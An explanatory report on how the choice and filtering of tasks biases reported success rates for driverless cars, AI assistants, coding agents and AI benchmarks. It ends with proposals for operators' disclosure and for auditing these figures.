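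Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3% higher.

Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time, but didn't match the human figures to Waymo's driving by time of day or part of the city. This lack of matching probably explains much of the weak result in San Francisco. Their human rate there, 2.40 crashes per million miles, covers the whole urbanised area, including suburbs around the city. The table compares Waymo's rate of 1.56 with that figure and the two from Chen and colleagues.

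| Human drivers compared | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco urbanised area | 2.40 | 35% |
| San Francisco county | 5.86 | 73% |
| The county, weighted by Waymo's routes | 8.08 | 81% |

The three human rates come from different years and somewhat different records, so the comparison is rough. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate in all three rows, but changing the comparison area can more than double the reported benefit.

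In the IIHS figures, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, but the Waymo car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. Fewer people can be hurt when one of the cars is empty. The public benefits from that, unless empty taxis add to the traffic, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better.

The check is also not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. No other company publishes enough data for the same calculation, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless trips in October 2023, but couldn't calculate a crash rate. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the driverless cars with a public crash rate may not be typical of the industry.

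### Three questions about the same cars

People who argue about automated cars are often answering different questions. They may be asking how human drivers would do on the roads the system drives, how the system would do on the roads people drive, or how it would do on roads it never drives. A hypothetical city shows how much the first two answers can differ.

| | Busy streets | Quiet streets |
|---|---|---|
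| Human crashes per million miles | 8 | 2 |
| System's crashes per million miles | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Share of human miles | 20% | 80% |
| Share of system's miles | 80% | 20% |

People crash 3.2 times per million miles overall and the system 1.1 times, so before any adjustment the system's crash rate is 66% lower. If people drove the system's mix of streets, they would crash 6.8 times per million miles, and the system's rate would be 84% lower than theirs. If the system drove people's mix, it would crash 0.8 times per million miles, which is 75% lower than people's rate.

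Waymo's adjusted figures estimate how often people would crash on the roads the system drives. This is the easiest of the three questions to answer, because people drive almost everywhere and their crash records cover nearly all of those roads. We can use the estimate to work out how many crashes the present service avoids.

**How the system would do on the roads people drive** comes closest to the full rate, and matters to anyone who wants to replace ordinary driving with automation. The analyst has to reweight the system's own crashes, so the system must have driven enough on each kind of road. The IIHS data include 64 police-reportable crashes across four cities, so they would give very rough results for most neighbourhoods. The 84% in the example would be the wrong answer here, even though the arithmetic is sound.

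The difference doesn't appear in Goodall's calculation, which uses a ratio of 2.01 for both people and Autopilot and so gives 9% either way. If the ratio were 2.01 for people but 3 for Autopilot, Autopilot's crash rate would still be 9% to 15% lower than people's on its own mix of roads or on fast roads alone. But it would be 20% higher on the manual drivers' mix.

Neither correction can show how the system would perform on roads it never drives, because the overlap assumption fails. Waymo's cars stop when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeds certain thresholds, and the cities in its published comparison get little snow. Human driving records from elsewhere show that conditions vary widely. Drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, but this difference doesn't show how the software would perform in either city.

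Teoh and colleagues therefore warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo expands later, or to other companies. But an IIHS study of Waymo's cars in 2017 found a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, close to the 68% found nine years later, after the company had moved into several new areas. This is reasonable evidence that the results would hold in another city with similar streets and weather, but not that they would hold in a snowstorm.

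### California's disengagement counts

Ranking self-driving companies against each other is harder than comparing one of them with human drivers. For years, journalists and investors tried to rank them by miles per disengagement, using California's disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when the software fails and hands over control, or when the test driver takes over for safety. Companies testing in the state had to report each one, along with their mileage.

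A company's disengagement rate depends heavily on where it tests. Suppose company A has 1 disengagement per 10,000 miles on quiet roads and 10 in a city centre, while company B has 0.5 and 6. If A does 95% of its testing on quiet roads and B does 80% of its testing in the centre, A will report 1.45 disengagements per 10,000 miles and B will report 4.9. A's rate is less than a third of B's, even though B is better in both places.

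An analyst could correct for this with mileage by type of road, but correcting for when test drivers take over would be much harder. A careful company tells its drivers to take over early and gets a high count. A reckless one can lower its count by telling them to wait, so the score would reward the more dangerous practice.

The reports also left out some of the most advanced driving. California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* explains that companies didn't have to report disengagements for vehicles under a deployment permit, which lets a company offer its service to the public. A company that moved its best cars from testing to deployment would remove their miles from the count, so its score could get worse as its technology improved.

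California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed its rules on 28 April 2026, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026). It had proposed to replace disengagement reports with measures of events more directly related to safety. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the adopted rules cover system failures, vehicles that come to a standstill and hard braking. They also widen collision reporting and require companies to report the miles their vehicles travel.

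The new measures depend less on a test driver's judgement, and companies must now report their mileage, which analysts need to calculate rates and most companies had kept private. A fair ranking will still require correcting for where and when each company drives, because cars need to brake hard more often in a crowded city centre than in a quiet suburb.

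## Which way does task choice bias results for AI assistants and agents?

An AI assistant can attempt almost any task people do on a computer, so its success rate depends heavily on who picks the tasks. Users decide what to ask, operators decide which requests to accept and count, and researchers decide what to put in their tests. These choices can bias results in either direction. Users' choices have probably made assistants look better in records of everyday use, but in one experiment they probably made AI tools look less helpful than they are. Some researchers leave out tasks that AI already does well, which lowers the scores.

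### Success rates in everyday use

Anthropic's Economic Index is a regular report on how people use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations from November 2025, just before it released a stronger model. Some came from Claude.ai, its chat website, and others from the API, which businesses mostly use to build Claude into their own software. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The table gives the task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of these conversations, succeeded half the time.

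| Source of tasks | Who chose them | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test | Researchers | About 2 hours |
| API | Mostly businesses | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | Mostly consumers | About 19 hours |

Anthropic gives two reasons for the gap, people's choice of tasks and their working in steps, but only the first is a filter. A person who splits a 19-hour project into ten parts and checks each one makes the work easier without excluding any of it, so the result measures Claude and the user together.

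The way Anthropic measured success may also matter. Claude read each conversation and judged whether the task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it. A transcript often doesn't show whether the client accepted the report or the code broke a week later. If Claude is too generous about success, or overestimates how long people take, the 19-hour figure is too high even if users choose their tasks at random.

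The difference between the API and Claude.ai is another reason not to attribute the whole gap to selection. People choose the tasks in both places, so selection can explain the difference only if consumers are much pickier about tasks than businesses. Back-and-forth with the user is at least as plausible an explanation, since just over half of Claude.ai conversations were collaborative, while most API use was automated. But Anthropic also describes the API tasks as typically more challenging, so the comparison doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

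The gap also looks larger in hours than in percentage points. The Decoder reports that Claude's success rate on the API fell from roughly 60% for tasks under one hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours. Tasks in the second group are at least five times as long as those in the first, so each doubling of task length lowered the success rate by at most about 6.5 points. At that rate, anything that raised the success rate by 6.5 points at every length would double the task length at which Claude succeeds half the time. Raising that length from 3.5 hours to 19 would take a gain of about 16 points, or less if the success rate falls more slowly than this.

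Selection can also hide how much harder long tasks are. Suppose Claude would succeed on 70% of all short tasks and 30% of all long ones. People bring every short task but only the more promising half of the long ones, and Claude succeeds on 50% of those. The recorded success rate would then fall by 20 points from short to long tasks, when the real fall is 40. Selection may have similarly hidden the effect of difficulty. Claude succeeded on 66% of tasks that required a college degree and 70% of those that required less than a high school education, a surprisingly small difference.

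Anthropic has already used these success rates in an economic forecast. It had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. Allowing for failures cut this to 1.2 points with the Claude.ai success rates and 1.0 with those from the API. If people avoid giving AI the tasks they expect it to fail, these rates are too high for the work that AI has yet to take on, and the cut should have been larger. However, newer models succeed more often, which raises the forecast.

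### Users who stay

For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) used data from one week in February to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude again judged whether each conversation succeeded.

| Comparison | Lead of experienced users |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points |
| Within the same narrow kind of task | About 3 points |
| Same kind of task, also allowing for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

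Task choice therefore seems to explain one or two of the five points. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have learned to get more out of Claude. That could be right, but Anthropic acknowledges that the experienced group excludes people who had a bad time with Claude and left.

Such departures could produce a lead of this size even if users learned nothing. Suppose Claude succeeds 80% of the time for half of new users and 60% for the other half, perhaps because of the work they do. The overall success rate for new users is then 70%. If half of the second group leaves within six months and everyone in the first group stays, the rate among those who remain is 73.3%. Comparing users on the same kind of task reduces this problem, but two requests for a financial model may still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

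A later survey has a similar filter. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) asked users how much of their work AI could do, and more than a third expected it to handle most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The analysis covered about 9,700 people and excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions. This exclusion reduces noise in the usage data, but people who tried Claude and found little use for it are probably underrepresented.

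The June edition also reports that the user and Claude went back and forth 13 times in a typical chat that produced a blog post or article. In Claude Code, which is designed for longer independent work, the typical session that produced one had a single user prompt. Comparing Claude's success rates on similar requests in both could help separate the effects of selection from those of working in steps. If the rates were about the same, step-by-step help would explain little of Claude's advantage in chat.

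### A trial that lost the tasks AI helps with most

METR's trial of AI coding tools shows the opposite bias. In its first study, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) describes a second study, begun in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers described each task before starting it, and the task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

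| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second study's estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup because of which developers and tasks were left out. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do about half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

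Random assignment doesn't correct for the tasks that developers withheld. It makes the comparison fair for the tasks they submitted, but the withheld tasks are probably those where AI saves the most time. A drug trial would have the same problem if the patients most likely to benefit refused to enroll because they might get the placebo.

Suppose developers withhold two of every ten tasks, and each task takes 10 hours without AI. If AI cuts the time by 4% on the submitted tasks and by half on the withheld ones, it saves 13% of the total time, about three times the 4% the study would find. If the withheld tasks take 20 hours each, the saving is 19%. The real share of withheld tasks is unknown, because the 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of tasks, which limits the bias.

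After random assignment, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI is too short, which again makes AI look less useful. Timing was unreliable too, because developers who use AI agents often work on something else while they wait.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, as many researchers do, but then the results would depend on which tasks METR picked. A third option is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

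The Anthropic and METR results are consistent. If people prefer to use AI on tasks where they expect it to work, Anthropic's records contain many of those tasks and METR's experiment contains too few.

### Whether people know where AI will help

Both biases depend on people being able to tell which tasks suit AI. If they guess badly, their choices may not bias the results much. METR warns that developers' own estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable.

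*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people greatly overestimate how much time AI saves on small tasks. On average they expected it to save 56 seconds, but it saved only 7.5. On the easiest tasks, using a chatbot was 10 seconds slower than working unaided. This gives some reason to doubt that the tasks METR's developers withheld were the ones with the largest gains. But anyone could finish the study's tasks in under five minutes, and an experienced developer is less likely to be wrong about the difference between 2 hours and 20 hours.

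Yu and colleagues also measured which tasks people give to AI. Each participant did four tasks and could use a chatbot for any of them. The tasks came in easier and harder versions, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. Participants used the chatbot for 38% of the easier versions and 57% of the harder ones.

This kind of choice makes an assistant look worse. If people face equal numbers of easier and harder tasks, the assistant gets 57 harder ones for every 38 easier ones, so 60% of its tasks are the harder kind. Suppose it succeeds on 98% of the easier tasks and 90% of the harder ones. Its full rate is then 94% and its served rate is 93.2%, so inflation is −0.8 points.

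The effect is small here because none of the tasks was difficult. People may well do the easiest tasks themselves because asking takes too long, and the hardest ones because they don't trust the answer. Whether reported reliability is too high or too low would then depend on whether they withhold more hard tasks or more easy ones. It might be too high in someone's first month with an assistant and too low later, or the reverse.

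Habit can also change which tasks people give to AI. In another of their experiments, people who had just done two tasks with AI used it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while people who had worked alone used it for 27.7%. If people get used to asking AI about everything, a larger share of its tasks will be easy, and its success rate can rise even if the model doesn't improve.

Requests on Claude.ai became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026. The schooling needed to understand a typical prompt fell from 12.2 years to 11.9, and personal use rose from 35% of conversations to 42%. Comparisons of success rates between those two months should adjust for this change.

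### Resolution rates and merge rates

Operators of customer-service agents usually report a resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent resolves. In Intercom's example for its Fin agent, the same 250 resolutions gave a rate of 25%, 33% or 50%, depending on which conversations were in the denominator.

The numerator of the resolution rate also needs checking, because it depends on how the operator counts customers who stop replying. Some got their answer and others gave up. If the operator counts them all as resolved, the rate includes failures as successes.

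A common measure for coding agents is the merge rate, the share of an agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the project's maintainers merge. The invented example below starts with 1,000 problems in a project's code and ends with 240 merged changes from the agent.

| Denominator | Number | Merge rate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 1,000 | 24% | Nothing |
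| Problems given to the agent | 400 | 60% | Work that developers kept for themselves |
| Pull requests the agent opened | 300 | 80% | Attempts the agent abandoned |
| Pull requests with a decision | 260 | 92% | Changes that maintainers haven't dealt with |

The 92% and the 60% describe the same agent in the same month. The 60% is usually more useful to a team deciding whether to hand over more work, because it counts unsuccessful attempts. Leaving out pull requests can be fair if they are recent and maintainers haven't had time to look at them, but it is misleading if maintainers have ignored them for months because the changes are poor.

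None of the four figures is the full rate. Developers will inflate the agent's merge rate if they give it only small, well-described fixes, and lower it if they make the quick fixes themselves and hand over the awkward jobs. A merge also doesn't prove that the agent did the work, since maintainers may have rewritten the change before accepting it.

### How test builders choose tasks

Results on a fixed test depend on which tasks its builders chose, rather than which tasks users chose. Three recent tests took their tasks from real work. The technology writer 数字生命卡兹克 describes RealReplicaBench, a set of e-commerce tasks from a team at Alibaba's international trading site, in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday personal tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used projects that freelancers had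 already completed.

| | RealReplicaBench | ShellBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | 1.6 million conversations with an e-commerce agent | 10.5 million requests to personal assistants | 550 freelance projects |
| Tasks in the test | 107 | 100 | 240 |
| Usual grader | A program | Another AI model | Three people |
| Best reported score | 60.75% | 62.5% | 2.5% at launch |

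The RealReplicaBench team sorted its conversations into 200,000 workflows and picked out about 2,000 with high commercial value. It then kept only the tasks it could reproduce and grade, about one in twenty. If each workflow counts as one task, the best model's success rate across all 2,000 could be anywhere from 3% to 98%, depending on how it would do on the tasks that were dropped.

The team had good reasons for this step. If a task depends on live prices, two models that attempt it a week apart face different tests. Grading by program also requires a definite result to check. In one task, an agent has to find the best of 20 suppliers in a mailbox of about 300 emails, label the right quote and flag three suspicious messages. A program can check the labels, but it could not easily judge whether a reply would persuade a supplier to lower the price.

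### Broken tasks and tasks that are hard to grade

Removing a broken task is legitimate. If a file is missing or the answer key is wrong, a skilled person would fail too, so the failure isn't evidence about the system. But removing tasks because they are hard to grade leaves part of the work unmeasured. People do ask agents to negotiate or to make a page look better, and an agent can do either well or badly.

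Removing tasks that are hard to grade could bias the score either way, because they aren't always hard for AI. Mazeika and colleagues found that the few projects AI completed successfully in 2025 were mostly creative ones, such as sound effects, logos and advertisements. They had tried detailed marking schemes, but work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They instead used human judges, who took an average of 11 minutes to compare an AI's work with the freelancer's and agreed 94.4% of the time. A task that is hard for a program to grade may therefore be quite easy for a person to grade.

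Test builders can also keep such tasks, and so include a wider range of work, if they use AI graders and accept a few more marking errors. In ShellBench, a model grades 90 of the 100 tasks against a list of true-or-false criteria. It agreed with people on 89.9% of a sample of these decisions.

Even removing broken tasks can introduce bias if a test's builders look for faults only in the tasks that models fail. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, of which 20 have faulty grading. Ten of these fail a model's right answers and ten pass its wrong ones. The model passes 108 of the 180 sound tasks, or 60%. If the builders check only its failures, they will find and remove the first ten faulty tasks but not the others, and its score will be 118 out of 190, or 62%. They should also check a random sample of passes.

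It isn't always clear that a task is broken, either. The Remote Labor Index requires complete instructions. Real clients often leave things out, and a good freelancer asks about them. An agent that guesses instead of asking would do better on this test than with those clients.

### Tests that leave out easy work

Tests are more useful for comparing models when the models don't all pass or all fail. Koc (2026) writes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that most of the benchmark's tasks include a complication, such as outdated records or accounts with similar names. He told Rubio-Licht (2026) in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that the team wanted tasks that "gave us good signals" about how models performed.

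Choosing only tasks that distinguish between models pulls scores towards the middle. Suppose people bring 1,000 tasks. Every model passes 600 of them, every model fails 100, and a typical model passes half of the other 300. The typical model's pass rate is 75% on all 1,000 tasks but 50% on a test of only those 300, so inflation is −25 points. The test is fine for ranking models, but a buyer who reads the 50% as a forecast will be too pessimistic.

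ShellBench's builders used several filters, and these may have had opposite effects.

1. They grouped similar requests and kept the 250 largest groups. This removed unusual requests, which may be harder.
2. A model read 100 requests from each group and dropped 17 groups that didn't hang together.
3. Developers turned descriptions of the remaining groups into tasks with realistic files, and two people checked each set of files.
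4. An automated review considered whether each task was fair and difficult enough, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.
5. Two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task.

The fourth step could also affect the ranking. If the review removed tasks because those two models passed them easily, it put the two models at a disadvantage against models that might have failed those tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol still came third of 19, so any effect can't have been overwhelming.

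Each task counts equally, no matter how many requests its group contained. An analyst could reweight the results to match what people ask for, but Koc and colleagues can't release the request data or summary statistics for privacy reasons. The data also came only from people who had agreed to share it.

Strict scoring also lowers the results, and its effect is easy to mistake for task difficulty. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion. One task asks it to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that support its choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220 times. In 518 attempts, the agent failed solely because it didn't name all the required files. Users who only want a restaurant would probably be happy with most of those answers.

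The way repeated attempts are counted can also raise the score. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. An operator that lets its agent retry and counts only the best result would report a score close to 75.1%, which is accurate only if someone can tell which attempt was right.

The Remote Labor Index has the clearest example of a filter that lowers a score. It started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. It excluded only whole categories and did not remove individual projects from the rest on the grounds that models had solved them.

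This exclusion could have mattered a great deal when the test came out. If a tenth of freelance projects are writing and AI succeeds on 80% of those, the best launch score of 2.5% on everything else would have meant a success rate of about 10% across all projects, four times the published figure. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Under the same assumptions, its success rate across all projects would be about 45%, so the exclusion now makes much less difference.

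The builders also excluded work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, and work that nobody can judge on the spot. They warn that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work. But that work includes customer service, which many companies already give to AI agents, so adding the excluded work back wouldn't necessarily lower the score.

The comparison with people is also filtered, because the test included only projects that the freelancer had completed successfully. This makes the human success rate 100% by design. Freelancers sometimes miss the brief or deliver work that the client rejects, but the test leaves those projects out. The score fairly measures how often AI matches successful professional work, but it exaggerates how far AI falls short of the freelancers a client might hire.

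## What operators should disclose and how outsiders can check it

Most of what outsiders need to judge an operator's success rate can fit on one page, and the operator's own software can produce most of the counts. The harder work is deciding which cases count as offered, scoring some of the excluded ones, and letting someone else check the results.

The page should give several figures because readers will use them for different purposes. A person whose request the system will accept needs the served rate. A buyer who plans to widen the service needs the full rate, or at least its range. A manager needs to know how many cases the staff will have to handle.

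### A minimum report

The table below fills in such a page for the running example of 10,000 requests, treated here as one month's work.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system correctly handles 95% of the requests it accepts and counts |
| Period and version | 1 to 31 July, same model throughout |
| Offered cases | 10,000 requests, counted on arrival, without spam or duplicates |
| Coverage | 80% (8,000 of 10,000) |
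| Served rate | 95% (7,600 successes and 400 failures) |
| Full rate | 76% to 96% with no assumptions; 87%, give or take 1 point, from an audit sample of 400 |
| Where excluded cases go | 1,400 to staff, 300 to a phone line, 200 back to the user, 100 already answered |
| Filter changes | From 1 July, requests with low confidence scores go to staff |

The operator should add a flow diagram showing how many requests each filter removed. In this invented breakdown, each row starts with the requests left over from the row above.

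| Filter | Requests reaching it | Removed | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tasks | 10,000 | 900 | Staff handle them |
| Rules on who may use the service | 9,100 | 300 | Users get a phone number |
| Check on input quality | 8,800 | 200 | Users get a request to try again |
| Confidence threshold | 8,600 | 500 | Staff handle them |
| Removal from the count afterwards | 8,100 | 100 | The system has already answered them |
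| None (served and counted) | 8,000 | – | – |

The last filter needs the closest look. The system answered 8,100 requests, and the operator then dropped 100 from its statistics. If all 100 were failures, the system's failure rate on the requests it answered was 6.2%, not 5%. The operator may have had a good reason to drop them, such as a fault in the scoring, but it should disclose that reason and how many requests it dropped.

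The operator should also count cases rather than attempts. If a user sends a blurred photograph and then a clear one, that counts as one offered case, which the system served. The 200 cases in the table are those where no usable input ever arrived.

An operator that can't afford an audit can still publish the range from 76% to 96%, which takes only arithmetic to calculate. If it instead corrects the rate by reweighting, it should name the features it used and state that it assumes excluded cases are no harder than served cases with the same features. The operator can use the same disclosure page if filtering makes the system look worse.

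Listing where excluded cases go isn't enough, because people don't always follow a referral. The operator should also find out how many of the 300 users who were given a phone number called it, and how many got what they needed.

The number of offered cases is often the hardest entry to establish. Clinical researchers have the same trouble counting the patients who could have joined a trial. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* recommends defining this group at the outset. Its investigators counted only patients who reached a hospital within three months of their injury. *Statistical analysis plan for a parallel group randomized clinical trial*, for a trial of treatments for depression, states that a full count is impossible because the researchers can't attend every meeting where doctors discuss possible participants. They will therefore report only the patients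 they screened. An operator should likewise disclose that it can't fully count the people who never sent a request because they knew the system wouldn't accept it.

### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Medical journals have decades of experience getting researchers to account for missing cases. Many endorse CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials that dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30-item version. Researchers must give their eligibility criteria, define who is in each analysis and explain how they handled missing data. They must also report losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons, and any important changes they made after the trial began. A flow diagram shows the number of participants at each stage from enrolment to analysis.

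A trial can meet every item on the reporting checklist and still exclude most patients. Hopewell and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting rather than design, and that it isn't a tool for grading a trial's quality. Similarly, an operator can disclose how it filters tasks and still use a bad filter, but the disclosure lets readers see the problem.

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, added 14 items for trials of AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* distinguishes between excluding people and excluding inputs. For example, a patient may be well enough for a CT scan, but the scan may be too poor for the AI to use. Researchers must state the minimum standard for inputs, and who applied it and when. If they obtained an input after randomisation, they must treat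 its removal as an exclusion from the analysis. They must also report how much data was missing and how poor inputs affected the patient's care. These requirements cover much of what an operator should disclose about the cases it excludes.

At the consensus meeting, 77% of the experts voted for the first wording of the item on poor inputs, short of the 80% needed to include it on the list. After a long discussion and a new wording, 97% voted for it.

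Studies of diagnostic tests that use AI have their own reporting guideline, STARD-AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) reports that more than 240 people helped to develop it and that it has 18 new or modified items. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, in a copy that one research team filled in, requires researchers to list the criteria for people and for data in the order they applied them, which provides the information needed for a flow diagram of filters. Researchers must also explain how they handled indeterminate results, and whether the disease is as common in their data as among the intended patients. Another item asks whether the AI's outputs are stored and open to audit. The team left that item and the one on error analysis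 blank.

None of the three guidelines requires researchers to run the AI on the inputs they excluded. A team can comply fully by reporting that it removed 16% of the images, without revealing that the AI does far worse on them.

Researchers also follow the items on inputs less often than the older ones. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI came out.

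| What the trial should report | Trials that complied |
|---|---|
| Criteria for including and excluding people | 98% |
| Criteria for including and excluding inputs | 74% |
| How researchers handled poor or missing inputs | 63% |
| Analysis of errors, or a reason for not doing one | 77% |
| Version of the AI | 20% |

These percentages include trials for which an item didn't apply, so compliance was probably lower among the trials where it did. The low figure for the version is a serious gap, because a success rate may not hold after an update.

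Pressure from journals may improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, which found that trials in journals endorsing the CONSORT checklist reported 25 of its 27 items more completely, though this doesn't prove that endorsement was the cause. Only three of the 52 journals in the study by Martindale and colleagues recommended or required CONSORT-AI. AI operators mostly publish their success rates on their own websites, where no editor can require corrections.

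### Driving studies and the evaluation contract

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives 15 recommendations for studies that compare automated cars with human drivers. The group that wrote it included staff of Waymo, Cruise, insurers and universities. Under the checklist, a study should describe the operational design domain, the dates, the locations and whether a person supervised the car. It should also report its inclusion and exclusion criteria, present final data that readers can trace back to the raw records, and draw conclusions only about the conditions it studied.

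Two of the recommendations would be useful to any operator. When researchers can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated system look worse. An operator that publishes a single figure for the full rate without an audit should therefore use 76% rather than 96%.

Scanlon and colleagues also recommend reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one company's cars average 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another company's cars average 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both companies' cars go 250,000 more miles per crash than human drivers, but the first company's cars have 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second's have 50% fewer. Failures per 1,000 requests are easier to compare than requests per failure for the same reason.

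Lin and colleagues propose a more general scheme called an evaluation contract, a written statement of the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim. They list five mismatches that can break this connection, and the contract has an entry for each. The last column shows how each applies to the running example.

| Mismatch | What goes wrong | What the operator should state |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The event counted isn't the ability claimed | Whether a request counts as a success if the user simply stops replying |
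| Exposure | The count of events has no suitable denominator | 10,000 offered requests and 8,000 served |
| Domain | The claim covers conditions nobody measured | The permitted tasks and users |
| Capture | Some events never enter the records | How a request or failure gets into the log, and who classifies it |
| Governance | The party with an interest in the result controls the evidence | Who can see the logs, and who chose the comparison |

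Evaluators should begin with the claim and then decide what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data the operator has. Operators should plan their record-keeping before launch, because missing information may be impossible to recover later. For example, an operator that doesn't log refused requests from the first day won't be able to work out what share of early requests it accepted.

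The contract is a proposal that the researchers haven't yet tested, and it doesn't fully account for filtering. An operator could meet the exposure requirement by reporting, for example, 400 failures in 8,000 served cases, without disclosing how many cases it was offered. The contract should therefore explicitly ask for the number of offered cases.

### What the law requires

US federal rules require makers and operators of automated cars to report certain crashes, but not mileage. NHTSA therefore publishes crash counts without adjusting them for mileage or driving conditions (*Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*).

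The counts can make careful companies look worse. A company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Some cars send data to the manufacturer as soon as an airbag goes off, while others send little or nothing, so their manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone.

Several organisations asked NHTSA for changes when the order came up for renewal in 2026. IIHS (2026) called for standardised monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May. It said the order was an early-warning system for defects, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for finding a faulty part, but without mileage the public cannot calculate a crash rate for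 most companies. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to ask for mileage.

The order's reporting rules have also changed. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage was under $1,000. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall after that date even if the cars drove no better. NHTSA kept the 30-second window for crash reports partly to avoid this kind of problem, since changing it would make trends harder to compare.

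California's new mileage reports provide a denominator for the miles the cars drive, but not a count of the trips a company turns down.

The EU AI Act's article on post-market monitoring requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, once those provisions apply. A provider could include refused cases in its monitoring plan, but the article doesn't specifically require it to count them or publish a success rate.

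The monthly counts in the contract for the Utah prescription pilot come closest to the full denominator, though they leave out patients who never apply.

### How to audit the figures

An audit should start with the raw request log. The log should record every request when it arrives, any filter that stopped it, and the outcome if the system answered. The operator should hand over a complete copy before it knows which entries the auditor will examine.

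The auditor then counts the entries in each row of the flow diagram again and compares the totals with records kept for other purposes, such as phone bills, payment receipts or the staff's own list of jobs. Monitors in the spinal injury trial similarly check whether the number of patients each hospital screened fits its expected admissions. NHTSA looks for missing crash reports in police records, news stories and complaints from drivers.

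Suppose the staff's list shows 1,700 requests from the AI system in July, while the flow diagram shows 1,400. If the extra 300 are real requests that were never logged, there were 10,300 offered cases. Coverage falls from 80% to 77.7%, and the lower limit on the full rate falls from 76% to 73.8%.

Recounting also shows how much the result depends on what counts as an event. For its study of driverless cars, IIHS discarded a quarter of the federal crash records it examined because the incident wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or no crash had happened. After it also removed crashes too minor for a police report, only about one in six records were left to compare with crashes involving human drivers.

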